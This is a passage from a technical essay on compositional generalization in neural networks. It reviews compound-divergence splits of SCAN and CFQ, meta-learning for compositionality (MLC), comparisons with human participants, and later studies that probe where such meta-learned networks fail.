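which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Atom divergence is 1 − C_α with α = 0.5, and compound divergence is 1 − C_α with α = 0.1. If we count only the pairings of question form and verb as compounds, the film example has an atom divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 1. If the test contained all four pairings equally often, half of its questions would use familiar pairings, and compound divergence would fall to 1 − 2(0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9), or about 0.46.

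The low α reflects the idea that whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs. A compound that makes up half of the test but 1% of training adds 0.34 to the similarity. With α = 0.5, it would add only 0.07.

Keysers and colleagues applied the method to SCAN and to CFQ, a dataset they built from a fixed set of rules. CFQ has 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which a network has to translate into database queries. Its atoms are these individual rules, and its compounds are groups of rules applied together. An algorithm then divided the examples to make compound divergence as high as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02.

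An LSTM and two kinds of transformer all scored at least 97% on a random split of CFQ, but between 15% and 19% on the splits with maximum compound divergence. On SCAN, they fell from about 100% to between 1% and 6%. On CFQ, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, and differences in length only 11% to 22%. The networks often left out part of the question, such as the word "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?". Each part was about as common in training as in test, so unfamiliar parts cannot explain the drop. The task-distribution explanation predicts this pattern, in which accuracy falls as the combinations become more novel.

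The method also exposes weaknesses that a single hand-picked split can miss. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, T5 scored 95.0% on the hand-picked "jump" split of SCAN but only 24.6%, 34.1% and 11.1% on three SCAN splits with maximum compound divergence.

Compound divergence does not control for answer length. On SCAN, the training answers in these splits are on average only 63% to 76% as long as the test answers, so length may still contribute to the failures. Compound divergence was also about 0.7, which leaves some overlap between the compounds in training and those in the test. The measure also depends on the rules used to generate the data, and a network may divide the task up differently. Success at high compound divergence would show that a network does not need to have seen those particular combinations of rules. It might still rely on some other regularity, as the networks with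 reduced decoders relied on how little memory SCAN requires.

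## When a network is trained on many small languages, how new are its test languages?

The most successful method of raising SCAN scores is meta-learning, or learning to learn, which trains a network on thousands of small languages, called episodes, instead of one language at length. The network has to use each language after seeing only a few examples of it. A test question can then differ from the examples that come with it, and its whole language can also differ from the languages in training. If only the question is new, a network may pass because it has learned which languages are likely to appear.

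### Shuffling the verbs of SCAN

*Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) applied this idea to the add-jump split. In every training episode, the verbs "jump", "run", "walk" and "look" swapped meanings among themselves, so "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. All other words, such as "twice" and "after", had the same meaning in every episode. The network received 20 commands with their translations, called the support set, and had to translate 20 other commands, called queries. It kept the support set in a memory and could look up the examples that best matched each word of a query.

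There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four actions to four verbs. Lake trained the network on 23 of them and withheld only the true one, in which "jump" means JUMP, "run" means RUN, and so on. In the test, the support set contained only the four verbs, each alone with its true action, and the network had to translate SCAN's composed "jump" commands. It averaged 99.95% correct over five runs. A similar network without the memory, trained on SCAN in the ordinary way, got 0.03%.

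Only the complete assignment of meanings to verbs was new. "Jump" means JUMP in six of the 24 assignments, and five of those six were used in training. "Jump" means JUMP and "run" means RUN in two of the 24, and one of those was used in training. No SCAN command contains more than two verbs, and Lake sampled the training commands from all of SCAN, including the test commands. So the correct translation of any test command could come up during training. For example, "jump twice" had the answer JUMP JUMP in five of the 23 training assignments, and "jump twice and run" had the answer JUMP JUMP RUN in one.

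A network could not pass by remembering these answers, though, because "jump twice" had a different answer in the other 18 assignments. It had to infer the meaning of "jump" from the support set in each episode. But it had to do this for only four words, and could learn "twice" and "around" in the ordinary way, over 10,000 episodes and with every verb. Lake's network seems to have done this. When he removed the part of training that rewarded the network for reproducing its support examples, accuracy fell to 5.43%, and the network typically still learned the fixed words but not the changing verbs.

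Lake also ran a stricter version that added 20 verbs and 20 actions. Each episode used four of the 24 verbs and four of the 24 actions, which allows about 2.7 billion ways to assign verbs to actions, and "jump" never meant JUMP in training. The network still got 98.71% of the test commands right, compared with 12.26% for ordinary training with the same enlarged vocabulary. In a similar test of "around right", "right" never had its true meaning in training, and the network scored 99.96%.

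These networks could take a new pairing of word and action from the support set and use it throughout the language. They can't have been repeating remembered answers, because the right answers never occurred in training. However, they had practised with "jump" in every kind of command and JUMP in every kind of answer, which the original add-jump split leaves out of training. Lake acknowledges that his network has only "a limited concept of 'variable'", because it has to know every possible word and action in advance.

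The choice of training languages also matters a great deal. Mitchell, Finn and Manning (2021), in *Challenges of Acquiring Compositional Inductive Biases via Meta-Learning*, found that success on SCAN was highly sensitive to how the training tasks were built and how the support sets were chosen. They call the existing methods "brittle and difficult to interpret". Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, add that someone has to supply training languages already known to be close in structure to the target. Lake's training languages, for example, were SCAN with the verbs shuffled. From the shuffling, a network can learn that one verb can take the place of another, which is much the same information that Gordon and colleagues built into their network as a symmetry.

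### How MLC works

Lake's experiments changed only the vocabulary, not the rules. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) changed both. Its method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), uses a standard transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable values.

The languages come from a meta-grammar, a procedure that generates grammars at random. Each language has four words that stand for colours and three function words that do something with the words around them. A function word takes either one argument, which comes before it, or two, one on each side. An argument can be a single word, written u, or a string of any length, written x. The rule then lists the arguments in some order, with or without repetition, up to a total of eight. For example, one rule for the function word "lug" is

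⟦u₁ lug x₁⟧ → ⟦x₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦x₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧.

If u₁ stands for RED and x₁ for BLUE, the answer is BLUE RED BLUE RED RED. Every language also has one fixed rule, which joins neighbouring phrases from left to right.

Once it has a grammar, the program generates instructions of up to eight words whose answers have up to eight colours. Fourteen of these, with their answers, become the support set, and ten more become queries. The transformer receives a query and all 14 support examples as one input, without the grammar, and produces a sequence of colours. Training adjusts its connections to make the target answer more likely, over 50 passes through 100,000 episodes. The network is also trained to answer the support examples themselves, which teaches it to look them up.

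Lake and Baroni freeze the network's connection weights at test time. Anything the network learns about a new language therefore exists only in its activity while it processes the examples, and nothing carries over to the next episode. This is called in-context learning.

### One episode, worked through

The following support set comes from Lake and Baroni's supplementary material. It uses the same rules as the test they gave to people.

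| What the examples show | Examples |
|---|---|
| Colour words | dax → YELLOW; fep → RED; blicket → PINK; gazzer → GREEN |
| "Wif" | blicket wif → PINK PINK PINK; dax wif → YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW |
| "Zup" | blicket zup fep → PINK RED PINK; fep zup dax → RED YELLOW RED |
| "Kiki" | blicket kiki fep → RED PINK; dax kiki blicket → PINK YELLOW |
| Combinations | blicket wif kiki fep → RED PINK PINK PINK; blicket kiki fep wif → RED RED RED PINK; fep kiki dax zup blicket → YELLOW PINK YELLOW RED; fep zup dax kiki blicket → PINK RED YELLOW RED |

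"Wif" repeats a colour three times, "zup" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" reverses the order of its two arguments. "Gazzer" appears only on its own in the study examples, like "jump" in the add-jump split, and all ten queries contain it.

The hardest query is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The example "blicket kiki fep wif" shows which function to apply first. Its answer is RED RED RED PINK, so "wif" repeats only "fep", and "kiki" then reverses the two halves. If "wif" applied to the whole phrase "blicket kiki fep", the answer would be RED PINK three times. The query therefore divides at "kiki". The left half, "gazzer zup fep", gives GREEN RED GREEN, and the right half, "dax wif", gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. "Kiki" puts the right half first, so the answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN RED GREEN. This answer has six colours, while no example has more than four.

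### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni gave this task to 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The participants learned the functions one at a time and could still see the examples when they answered the queries. The words and colours varied from person to person. The participants gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples.

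People's mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of the mistakes (24.4%), they translated each word into exactly one colour, as if "wif" were a colour word. In another common mistake, they kept the colours in the order of the words when "kiki" should have reversed them.

Lake and Baroni wanted a network that would make the same mistakes as their human participants. The training target for a query was the correct answer about 80% of the time, and an answer with one of these human-like errors the other 20%. They chose this ratio to match the participants' accuracy.

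Over ten training runs, the network's most probable answers were right 92.9% of the time on average. In the most systematic run, they were right for every query. When answers from that run were sampled in proportion to the probabilities the network gave them, accuracy was 82.4%, and 77.8% on the longer answers. A transformer of the same design, trained only on the 14 examples of this one language, got no queries right in any of ten runs.

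The network's 82.4% is close to the human 80.7% largely because Lake and Baroni built the human error rate into the training. The network also tended to make more errors on the queries that people got wrong more often (a correlation of 0.79 over the ten queries), which is more informative. But a symbolic program that used the correct grammar and made the same kinds of error predicted the human answers about as well as the network did. The log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each model makes the actual answers, were −357.2 for the program and −358.1 for the network, and Lake and Baroni count differences of less than 8 as ties. Two very different mechanisms fit the human data equally well on this task, so the fit does not show which of them the network resembles internally.

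The network did better than the symbolic program in a second experiment, where 29 other people guessed the meanings of invented phrases without seeing any examples. Their answers depend on their preferences, and no grammar determines which are correct, so this result is evidence about how flexibly the network can imitate people, not about whether it uses rules.

Lake and Baroni also applied MLC to the standard benchmarks. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same transformer trained in the ordinary way.

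| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, add "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00% | 99.94% |
| COGS, familiar structures with new uses of words | 93.92% | 99.13% |

Here the training episodes were again shuffled versions of the benchmark. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni took commands from the training half of each split and randomly swapped the four verbs and two directions among themselves, then did the same with the six actions. In the "jump" split, this can turn "walk twice" into "jump twice" and, by their description of the procedure, can even pair it with the correct answer, JUMP JUMP. For COGS, they swapped words within categories such as common nouns and proper nouns, so the designers told the network which words belong to the same category. The 99.78% on "jump" therefore shows that the network can look up a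 word's current meaning and use it in constructions it has practised with that word, which is different from the ability the split was designed to test.

### Two counts of the validation languages

Besides the test they gave to people, Lake and Baroni set aside 200 validation episodes with ten queries each, on which MLC averaged 95.3%. They counted a validation language as new if its grammar differed from every training grammar by more than the order of the rules. By this definition, two languages with the same function rules count as different if "dax" means RED in one and BLUE in the other. With eight words and six colours, there are about 600,000 ways to name the parts of a single set of three function rules, so a validation language could easily count as new when only its naming differs from that of a training language.

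Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked how often validation episodes repeated the rules of training episodes. They compared only the rules, ignoring colour assignments and function names. In 179 of the 200 validation episodes, the same combination of three function rules had already occurred in training.

Hannah Willkomm, Tim Woydt and colleagues published a more refined count in November 2026, in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They described each rule by its form, meaning the number and type of its arguments and the order in which it repeats them. For example, "wif" has the form ⟦u F⟧ → ⟦u⟧⟦u⟧⟦u⟧, whatever the function F is called. The 100,000 training languages contain 1,322 such forms in 23,197 combinations.

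| Function rules of the validation language | Languages |
|---|---|
| The same three forms occur together in a training language | 178 |
| All three forms occur in training, but never together | 21 |
| One form never occurs in training | 1 |

The order of the rules can matter too, because when two rules fit the same phrase, the first one in the list applies. If the order also has to match, 147 of the 200 languages still have a counterpart in training.

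Five of the six people who wrote the 2026 paper also worked on the 2025 one, so the second count refines the first rather than independently confirming it. But both counts use the episodes that Lake and Baroni released, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

The average validation score is almost no evidence of whether a network can learn a kind of rule it has never met. Only one validation language has an unfamiliar form, and it contributes ten of the 2,000 queries, so a network that failed all ten would lose half a percentage point. A network might score well by recognising which of about 1,300 known forms fits the examples and then filling in the current words and colours. This would be the task-distribution explanation applied to whole languages.

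The network did not depend on having seen all three of a language's rules together. Willkomm and colleagues trained their own copy of the transformer, which answered 1,903 of the 2,000 validation queries correctly (95.2%). The 178 languages with familiar combinations supply only 1,780 queries, so even if it got all of those right, it must also have got at least 123 of the other 220 right. Some of these may have needed only one function or none, in which case a new combination of rules would have made little difference.

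### Easy and hard queries

The average also depends on which types of query are common. Willkomm and colleagues sorted the validation queries by the last function applied, which takes in the whole phrase. Their transformer got more than 99% right when the query contained no function, as in a plain list of colour words, or when the last function took a single one-word argument. When the last function took two arguments of any length, as "kiki" does, it got 74.0% right. An LSTM they trained by the same method scored 87.8% overall but only 48.9% on these two-argument queries.

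Both networks scored above 90% on four types of query, which make up 74.2% of the validation set, so the transformer's 95.2% is mostly a score on easy queries. It must still have got at least 81% of the rest right to reach that total. Almost all its errors were in applying functions, not in identifying colours. In 96 of its 97 wrong answers, it used only colours that belonged in the correct answer but put them in the wrong order or repeated them the wrong number of times.

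Woydt and colleagues illustrate this with the validation episode on which the released network did worst, getting 41% of sampled answers right. One function word, "gazzer", repeats a phrase three times, and another, "fep", repeats it twice. Several examples use "gazzer", but only one uses "fep". In that example, a colour word followed by "gazzer fep" gives six copies of the colour. Since "gazzer" accounts for three copies, "fep" must double them. The network often treated "fep" as if it also meant three times.

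That figure needs some care because Woydt and colleagues sampled ten answers per query from a network deliberately trained to make human-like errors. Sampling alone lowers this network's accuracy on the whole validation set from 95.7% to 83.8%, according to Willkomm and colleagues. But imitation of human errors doesn't explain the confusion between "fep" and "gazzer", because Woydt and colleagues repeated the test with five networks, including one that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct rule applications, and all five scored between 37% and 42% on this episode. The rule for "fep" is also among the simplest the meta-grammar can produce. The episode was hard because the network had to work out the rule from a single example that also involved another function.

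### What Lake and Baroni claimed

These counts are consistent with the 2023 paper. Lake and Baroni concluded that MLC succeeds when a new episode is in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the training episodes as a whole, even if its queries are unlike its examples. They added that meta-learning alone will not let a standard network handle episodes outside that distribution. Willkomm and colleagues accept that their count does not contradict the paper, because Lake and Baroni offered the scores as evidence of systematicity compared with people who answered the same questions.

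The test Lake and Baroni gave to people illustrates the condition. Its longest query goes well beyond the 14 examples, with more words, more colours and a word that had appeared only on its own. They also controlled novelty more strictly here than in the validation episodes. They removed from training any language that would match this one if its words and colours were changed, so the combination of "wif", "zup" and "kiki" was new to the network.

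But the individual rules were common. The meta-grammar gives a function two arguments half the time, lets both be strings in a quarter of those cases, and reverses them in about 30% of the cases where both are strings. We would therefore expect about 11,000 rules like "kiki" and about 18,000 like "wif" among the 300,000 function rules in training. The network had to combine three rules that had not appeared together in training, but it did not have to learn a new kind of function rule.

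Lake and Baroni did test some unfamiliar rules, and the results are the best evidence for their side. In their supplementary material, they identified 26 rules with no equivalent in any training episode, even under other names, and built 130 new episodes around them. In one episode, a function took two one-word arguments, x and y, and output "y y y x y y x y". The three networks they tested all got over 99% of the answers right, which they could not have done with only a fixed list of known rules.

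How much the result proves depends on what the queries required. Each new rule had the maximum length of eight colours, so its arguments could only be one word long. Suppose an example shows that "dax fep lug" gives BLUE BLUE BLUE RED BLUE BLUE RED BLUE, where "dax" means RED and "lug" means BLUE. To answer a query with two other colour words, the network can copy the example and replace the two colours. This is real generalisation, because the network must keep track of which word supplied which colour, but it does not require the network to apply the new rule to the output of another rule. Willkomm and colleagues observe of similar tests of their own that a longer rule of this kind makes the answer longer without making it more compositional.

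The 26 rules also closely resembled rules in the training set. There are 2⁸ − 2 = 254 ways to fill eight places with two arguments so that both appear. If the 26 were the only ones missing, the network was trained on about nine tenths of them. Its success is evidence that it can generally copy and fill patterns of this type, but does not show whether it can handle a different type of rule, a longer answer or a new arrangement of functions, where Willkomm and colleagues report failures.

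### Whether people learn in the same way

People may depend on practice too. The adults in the experiment had decades of experience with language, including words that repeat things ("twice") and words that reverse their order ("after"). Nobody has counted how many of the three rules had a form that was new to them. If people do rely on this experience, the 100,000 episodes are a rough substitute for it, and it would be unfair to expect a network to succeed without them.

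*Is human compositionality meta-learned?* (2024) builds on this to suggest that human compositionality might have emerged much as it does in networks like MLC. In these networks, an outer loop slowly changes the connections over many episodes, and an inner loop infers the current language from its examples while the connections stay fixed. Even if the outer loop has no built-in preference for compositional solutions, it can produce an inner loop that behaves compositionally. The commentary also considers what this hypothesis would predict about the brain and children's development.

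In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks*, a network was trained on many tasks and then given examples of a new one, in which it had to combine colours with animals. It responded correctly to combinations missing from the examples. Like people on the same task, it also did better when similar trials came in blocks than when they were mixed together, so its resemblance to human learning went beyond giving correct answers.

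Lake and Baroni say their procedure, with its long series of related grammars, is not a plausible account of how children develop. They defend only the broader principle that incentive and practice can improve systematicity. They point out that children get better at learning words as they grow older, and that their ability to combine functions changes between infancy and preschool. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2025), Irie and Lake develop this principle further and present it as a general way to address long-standing weaknesses of neural networks.

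If the principle is right, the number of familiar rules in a test is not an objection in itself, because people would also have acquired their abilities through practice. The disagreement is then about whether practice produces an inner loop that can work out and combine rules in general, or one that handles only the practised forms and forms close to them. Willkomm and colleagues propose training on a wider range of languages to see whether the failures they found disappear or only move to the edge of the new range.

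## Does the trained network still apply a rule when the task changes?

Training on many small languages may teach a network general rules, or may only make it familiar with certain kinds of episode. Researchers have tested this by changing episodes in controlled ways, using the networks that Lake and Baroni trained with MLC and other networks trained by the same method.

### New questions about the same language

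The smallest change is to keep a language's rules and examples and ask a new question. Some of the original questions are already hard, and in the validation episode the networks confused "twice" with "three times". That episode had only one example of "twice", but one example is often enough. In episodes that Willkomm and colleagues generated for *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, their transformer got 77% of queries right when one example showed the rule, and 89% when two or more showed it.

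Ambiguity was a second source of error in the hard episode. "A before B twice" can mean A before (B twice) or (A before B) twice, and one of the examples favours the first reading. Woydt and colleagues found that some of the network's wrong answers fitted one grouping and some fitted the other.

They distinguish this from a systematic error, in which a network consistently applies a wrong assumption. In another validation episode, the word for "around" puts one phrase on both sides of a single word, so "A thrice around B C" should give AAA B AAA C. The network usually gave AAA BC AAA, as if "around" applied to both of the words after it. That is wrong under the hidden grammar, but a network with a perfectly general rule for "around" could make the same mistake.

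Goodale and Mascarenhas looked for unsystematic errors in a network's answers to a test that Lake and Baroni had given to people. In the test, "wif" repeats a colour three times, "zup" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" reverses the order of two phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the 14 examples, generated 100 new query strings, and tried each string with different assignments of words to colours. Their network had been trained on correct answers, without the human-like errors that Lake and Baroni added for other networks. It got 51 strings right under every assignment, 25 wrong under every assignment, and 24 right under only some assignments.

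The 25 constant failures could come from a consistent misreading of the grammar. The other 24 are harder to explain that way, because only the words and colours changed, and no rule in the language depends on them.

One of the strings they examined closely has the form "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", where "gazzer" is the word that appears only on its own in the examples. If "dax" means YELLOW and "gazzer" means GREEN, the answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. In many of the languages where the network failed on this string, it could answer a query from the original test that had the same three functions in the same places.

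Across 4,320 assignments, the network was right 46% of the time. In another 24% of cases, it gave the answer that results from applying "zup" to everything after it. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this as a possible reading, although it isn't the intended one. The study examples are evidence against it, since "fep zup dax kiki blicket" gives PINK RED YELLOW RED, which shows "zup" applying before "kiki". The remaining 30% of answers fit neither reading. Brenden Lake suggested shuffling the examples, in case their original order was unusually difficult. Shuffling raised accuracy to 64%, but 14% of answers still fitted neither reading.

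Accuracy also depended on which colour "gazzer" stood for.

| Colour of the word seen only alone | Examples in fixed order | Examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 16.1% | 41.4% |
| Pink | 38.5% | 67.4% |
| Purple | 50.3% | 69.0% |
| Red | 53.8% | 75.8% |
| Blue | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| Green | 62.1% | 73.5% |

An operation that treats all colours alike would not produce these differences. The task-distribution explanation doesn't obviously predict them either. The meta-grammar assigns colours at random, so yellow should have been about as common in training as green. Accidents of training are a more likely cause. Still, the simplest version of the representation explanation requires the network's codes for colours to be fully interchangeable, and the results show that they are not.

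### Longer questions and longer rules

Willkomm and colleagues found that accuracy fell well before the training limits of eight words and eight colours. As queries grew from two words to eight, their transformer's accuracy dropped from 98.4% to 64.5%, and their LSTM's dropped from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both networks still reproduced at least 99% of the study examples. The transformer's accuracy also fell, from 92.7% at three words to 67.1% at eight, when the researchers used the same 293 languages and the same examples for every query length, so harder languages do not fully explain the drop.

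Function words explain only part of this decline. Given a plain list of eight colour words, a network only has to output the eight colours in order. The transformer got 98.8% of these lists right when they repeated a single word, but only 64.0% when they mixed several. It seems to have had trouble tracking its position in a long sequence, which could happen even in a network that represents the words well.

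Accuracy also depends on how the words are divided around the function word, even when the rule and the query length stay the same. In seven-word queries with a rule like "kiki", the transformer got 74% to 78% right when one side of the function word held a single word, but only 36% to 51% when both sides held several. A general operation for reversing two phrases should not depend so heavily on that division.

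Giving the transformer more examples could make it less accurate. It was trained with 14 examples per episode and answered about 90% of queries correctly with 14, but only 2% with 40. With 40, it could reproduce only 4% of the examples themselves, so the longer input evidently disrupted even simple lookup. An LSTM with a separate memory for examples stayed at 80% to 83% accuracy, which suggests that the failure comes from how the transformer processes its input and reveals little about the rules it learned.

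The two papers seem to disagree about long rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "thrice" to "repeat n times" in the original test and found that accuracy fell gradually as n rose from 2 to 8, much like the frequency of such rules in training. Willkomm and colleagues found no such decline. Their transformer got more than 93% of queries right at every rule length from two to eight colours, although the shortest rules appeared in 74% of training items and the longest in only 0.2%.

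The queries probably explain the difference. Willkomm and colleagues applied one rule to one or two single words, so the network could copy the pattern from an example and put in different colours. Goodale and Mascarenhas used the original test queries, some of which combine several functions. The answer to "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif", for instance, has n + 3 colours, so when n is 6 it already has nine, one more than any answer in training. A long rule therefore becomes hard only when the network has to combine it with another function or when the answer exceeds eight colours.

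### Why the network cannot copy some examples

The network failed completely on "repeat n times" when n was outside the range from 2 to 8. It failed even when it could copy the answer from its input, although its training had included this kind of copying. For instance, if an example showed "dax wif" followed by nine yellows and the query was also "dax wif", the network still got it wrong.

The networks fail at nine or more repetitions because they learned a limit on output length. When Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight colours of a longer answer, both of their networks assigned a probability of at least 0.98 to stopping there. Their transformer reproduced none of the examples with more than eight output colours, but it reproduced at least 85% of the examples with nine or ten input words. This failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the transformer had learned the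 rule.

The limit can't explain the failure at n = 1, where the answer is a single colour. Every function in training gave at least two colours. When Willkomm and colleagues demonstrated a function that returned its one-word argument unchanged, their transformer reproduced only 38% of the examples. It got none of 653 simple new queries right and nearly always gave the colour twice, because what it had learned about functions in training outweighed the examples it was shown.

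A network can also fail on a new rule length that falls within the range it was trained on. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network on rules of every length from two to eight except four, and it could not reliably apply "repeat four times". They expect people who had seen the other lengths to manage it easily. A network trained with all lengths equally common struggled to generalise at all, perhaps because longer rules leave less room for combinations in an answer of eight colours.

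Lake and Baroni's networks handled the 26 unfamiliar rules well, but all of those rules had a familiar length, so this success does not show that the networks could apply a rule of a new length.

### Rules of a new form

Willkomm and colleagues then asked what kind of novelty makes the network fail. A network may fail to apply a new rule because the examples show it too rarely, so they compared different new rules that appeared equally often in the examples.

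In the control condition, a function word stands between two single words and produces seven colours. There are 2⁷ − 2 = 126 ways to fill the seven places so that both words contribute. In training, 19 of these patterns had occurred only with functions that can also take longer phrases, so combining them with a single-word function was new, although each part was familiar. The transformer got 95.3% of queries right with these 19 patterns, and 95.6% with 19 patterns that had occurred with single-word functions in training.

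The researchers also changed one property that is the same in every training language, such as the position of the function word or the number of arguments. The table gives the transformer's results.

| Rule | Examples reproduced | New queries right |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar two-argument form | 100% | 95% |
| New pairing of familiar parts | 100% | 95% |
| Function word first, one argument | 91% | 45% |
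| Function word first, two arguments | 69% | 13% |
| Function word last, two arguments | 68% | 15% |
| Three arguments | 100% | 34% |
| Second argument ignored, first one doubled | 100% | 31% |

When the function word moved in a two-argument rule, the network failed on nearly a third of the examples themselves, so the low scores aren't clear evidence of a failure to generalise. The last two rows are more informative because the network reproduced the examples but still got only about a third of new queries right. The number of times the examples showed the rule can't explain this result.

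In the successful control, a seven-colour rule almost always applies to single words, whatever the grammar permits, because answers can't exceed eight colours. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that the examples of a "new" pairing therefore look just like examples from training, and that only the hidden grammar is new. The comparison shows that accuracy depends on whether the examples have a familiar form, but not that the network took a rule apart and recombined its components.

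The errors fit this interpretation. When the function word came first, the usual wrong answer contained one colour for every word, including the function word. Some of the networks had learned to imitate similar word-by-word errors made by human participants, but the network that had not learned them gave such answers at least as often. With the ignored argument, that network got 66% of new queries right, compared with 25% to 31% for the other three transformers. The severity of the failures therefore varies between networks trained by this method.

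Another experiment bears more directly on representations. In every training language, a colour word stands for one colour. Willkomm and colleagues gave one word two colours, for example "dax" for BLUE YELLOW, showed it only in combination with other words, and then queried it on its own. The transformer never worked out a two-colour meaning, though it worked out every meaning in a control with ordinary one-colour words. In 328 of 1,000 episodes, it reproduced all 14 examples, including those where the word contributed two colours, and then gave a single colour for the word alone.

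A network with a reusable code for "dax" would use the same meaning in both places. This network must have reproduced the examples some other way, probably by looking up the whole answer, so its correct answers on combinations containing "dax" were not evidence that it had a meaning for the word. "Dax" was unlike any word in training, so we can't conclude that the network handles ordinary colour words this way.

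### Two familiar rules in one question

The most serious failure involves only familiar rules. Willkomm and colleagues built languages in which one function word, f, joins the phrases on either side of it in reverse order, and another, g, joins them in their original order. Each kind of rule makes up about 30% of the two-argument rules in training.

The order of the hidden rules determines how to group a query that contains both f and g. The examples show the two words separately and together. The researchers checked that every grammar that the meta-grammar allows and that fits the examples gives the same answers to the queries. All the networks reproduced every example.

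Suppose a, b, c and d mean RED, BLUE, GREEN and PINK, and f comes before g in the rule list. The query "a f b g c f d" then has the structure ((a f (b g c)) f d). The innermost part, "b g c", gives BLUE GREEN. The first f puts RED after it, which gives BLUE GREEN RED. The second f puts PINK in front, so the answer is PINK BLUE GREEN RED.

The researchers asked this question both whole and in two parts. In the second part, they replaced the inner expression with words for its correct answer.

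| Query | Correct answer | Transformer right |
|---|---|---|
| Inner part: a f b g c | BLUE GREEN RED | 100% |
| Outer part: b c a f d | PINK BLUE GREEN RED | 98.8% |
| Whole: a f b g c f d | PINK BLUE GREEN RED | 0% |

These figures come from 5,000 sets of three queries. The transformer answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of the sets but never answered the whole query correctly. In the mirror-image test (gfg, with g first in the rule list), it answered both parts correctly every time and the whole query 2.6% of the time. Lake and Baroni's network without human-like errors showed the same pattern, answering 0% and 2.0% of the whole queries correctly in the two tests. The LSTM seldom answered both parts correctly, so its failures on the whole queries reveal little.

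This result is the hardest for the representation explanation because most of the usual explanations for failure don't apply. The seven-word query and four-colour answer are both within the trained range. The rules are of a familiar kind, the examples demonstrate them, and the network can carry out each part. If it had an operation for f that applied to any phrase, it could use the result of the inner part as input to the outer part. Fodor and Pylyshyn required this kind of structure-sensitive operation.

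The network may have the operations but run out of steps. A transformer with three encoder layers and three decoder layers can carry out only so many operations in sequence, and the representation explanation allows for limits on capacity. Willkomm and colleagues point out that the transformer answered every fff query correctly, although these queries are just as long and contain as many functions. But the answer to "a f b f c f d" is the four colours in reverse, however we group the words, so a network could produce it by reversing the whole list once.

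The transformer gave this full reversal for 80.5% of the fgf queries. In our example, that answer would be PINK GREEN BLUE RED, as if g were another f. Willkomm and colleagues also trained deeper networks and found no consistent improvement, but they measured this on the ordinary validation queries, so a limit on the number of steps remains possible.

The network trained without human-like errors made different mistakes. Of its answers to fgf queries, 54% would have been correct if g had come first in the rule list, and another 36% matched some other grouping of the words. It may have applied f and g correctly but in the wrong order, which would be better for the representation explanation because both operations would still be intact. However, the order also matters in "a f b g c", which the network got right in the same language, so it did not group the words consistently.

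On other queries that mixed f and g three times, the first transformer's accuracy ranged from 26.1% to 98.8%. When the examples showed the two function words in only one order, it correctly answered 84% to 87% of queries with the other order if f came first in the rule list, but only 5% to 12% if g came first. The network thus has some ability to combine functions, but that ability depends on how they are arranged.

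### The same method with pictures

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied MLC to puzzles on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured cells. In one episode, L-shaped objects might move down one cell, green objects might flip, and any object that shares the grid with a particular grey object might grow. A green L would then move and flip, and would also grow if the grey object were on the grid.

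Each episode gave the network 12 examples, six with a single transformation and six with two, and a query that required three. The three-way combinations in the test had not occurred in training, and the network averaged 86.7% over four ways of dividing the data. This is good evidence that MLC can produce substantial generalisation outside artificial languages.

Removing the single transformations from the examples lowered accuracy to 75.3%, while removing the two-step examples lowered it to 21.0%. Each change removed six of the 12 examples, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. Accuracy without the two-step examples varied greatly between the four divisions of the data, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

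Mondorf and colleagues suggest that combining three transformations is harder than building on pairs. Willkomm and colleagues interpret this as the same dependence on practised combinations that they saw in their own tests. If the network could apply any transformation to the result of another, it should need the pairs much less. But the pairs may also supply information that the single examples lack, such as which transformation comes first. The order matters because rotating and then reflecting can give a different result from reflecting and then rotating. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the two-rule test, where the examples determine the answer.

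### What the defenders can reply

Lake and Baroni limited their claim to episodes like those in training, and they reported that MLC failed completely on SCAN's length split and on the new sentence structures in COGS. Answers with nine colours, functions with three arguments and words with two colours are all outside that claim. These failures help us understand what the network learned, but they do not refute the 2023 paper.

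The two-rule test and the decline between two and eight words, however, involve only queries within the trained range. A defender of the representation explanation could still call these queries untypical, because 76.5% of training queries used no more than one function and only 8% had six or more words, whereas the fgf queries have three functions and seven words. But the defender would then be giving up much of that explanation. If a network needs a structure to be common before it can apply rules it already handles separately, its accuracy depends on the distribution of tasks, as the rival explanation predicts.

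People might fail some of these tests too. They made mistakes on the original queries, and nobody has given them the new query strings or the two-rule test. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not show the same failures, but argue that those who propose MLC as an account of human systematicity should test this. If people failed in the same way, MLC would be a better model of human behaviour, but the network's failure to combine its two correct answers would still need an explanation.

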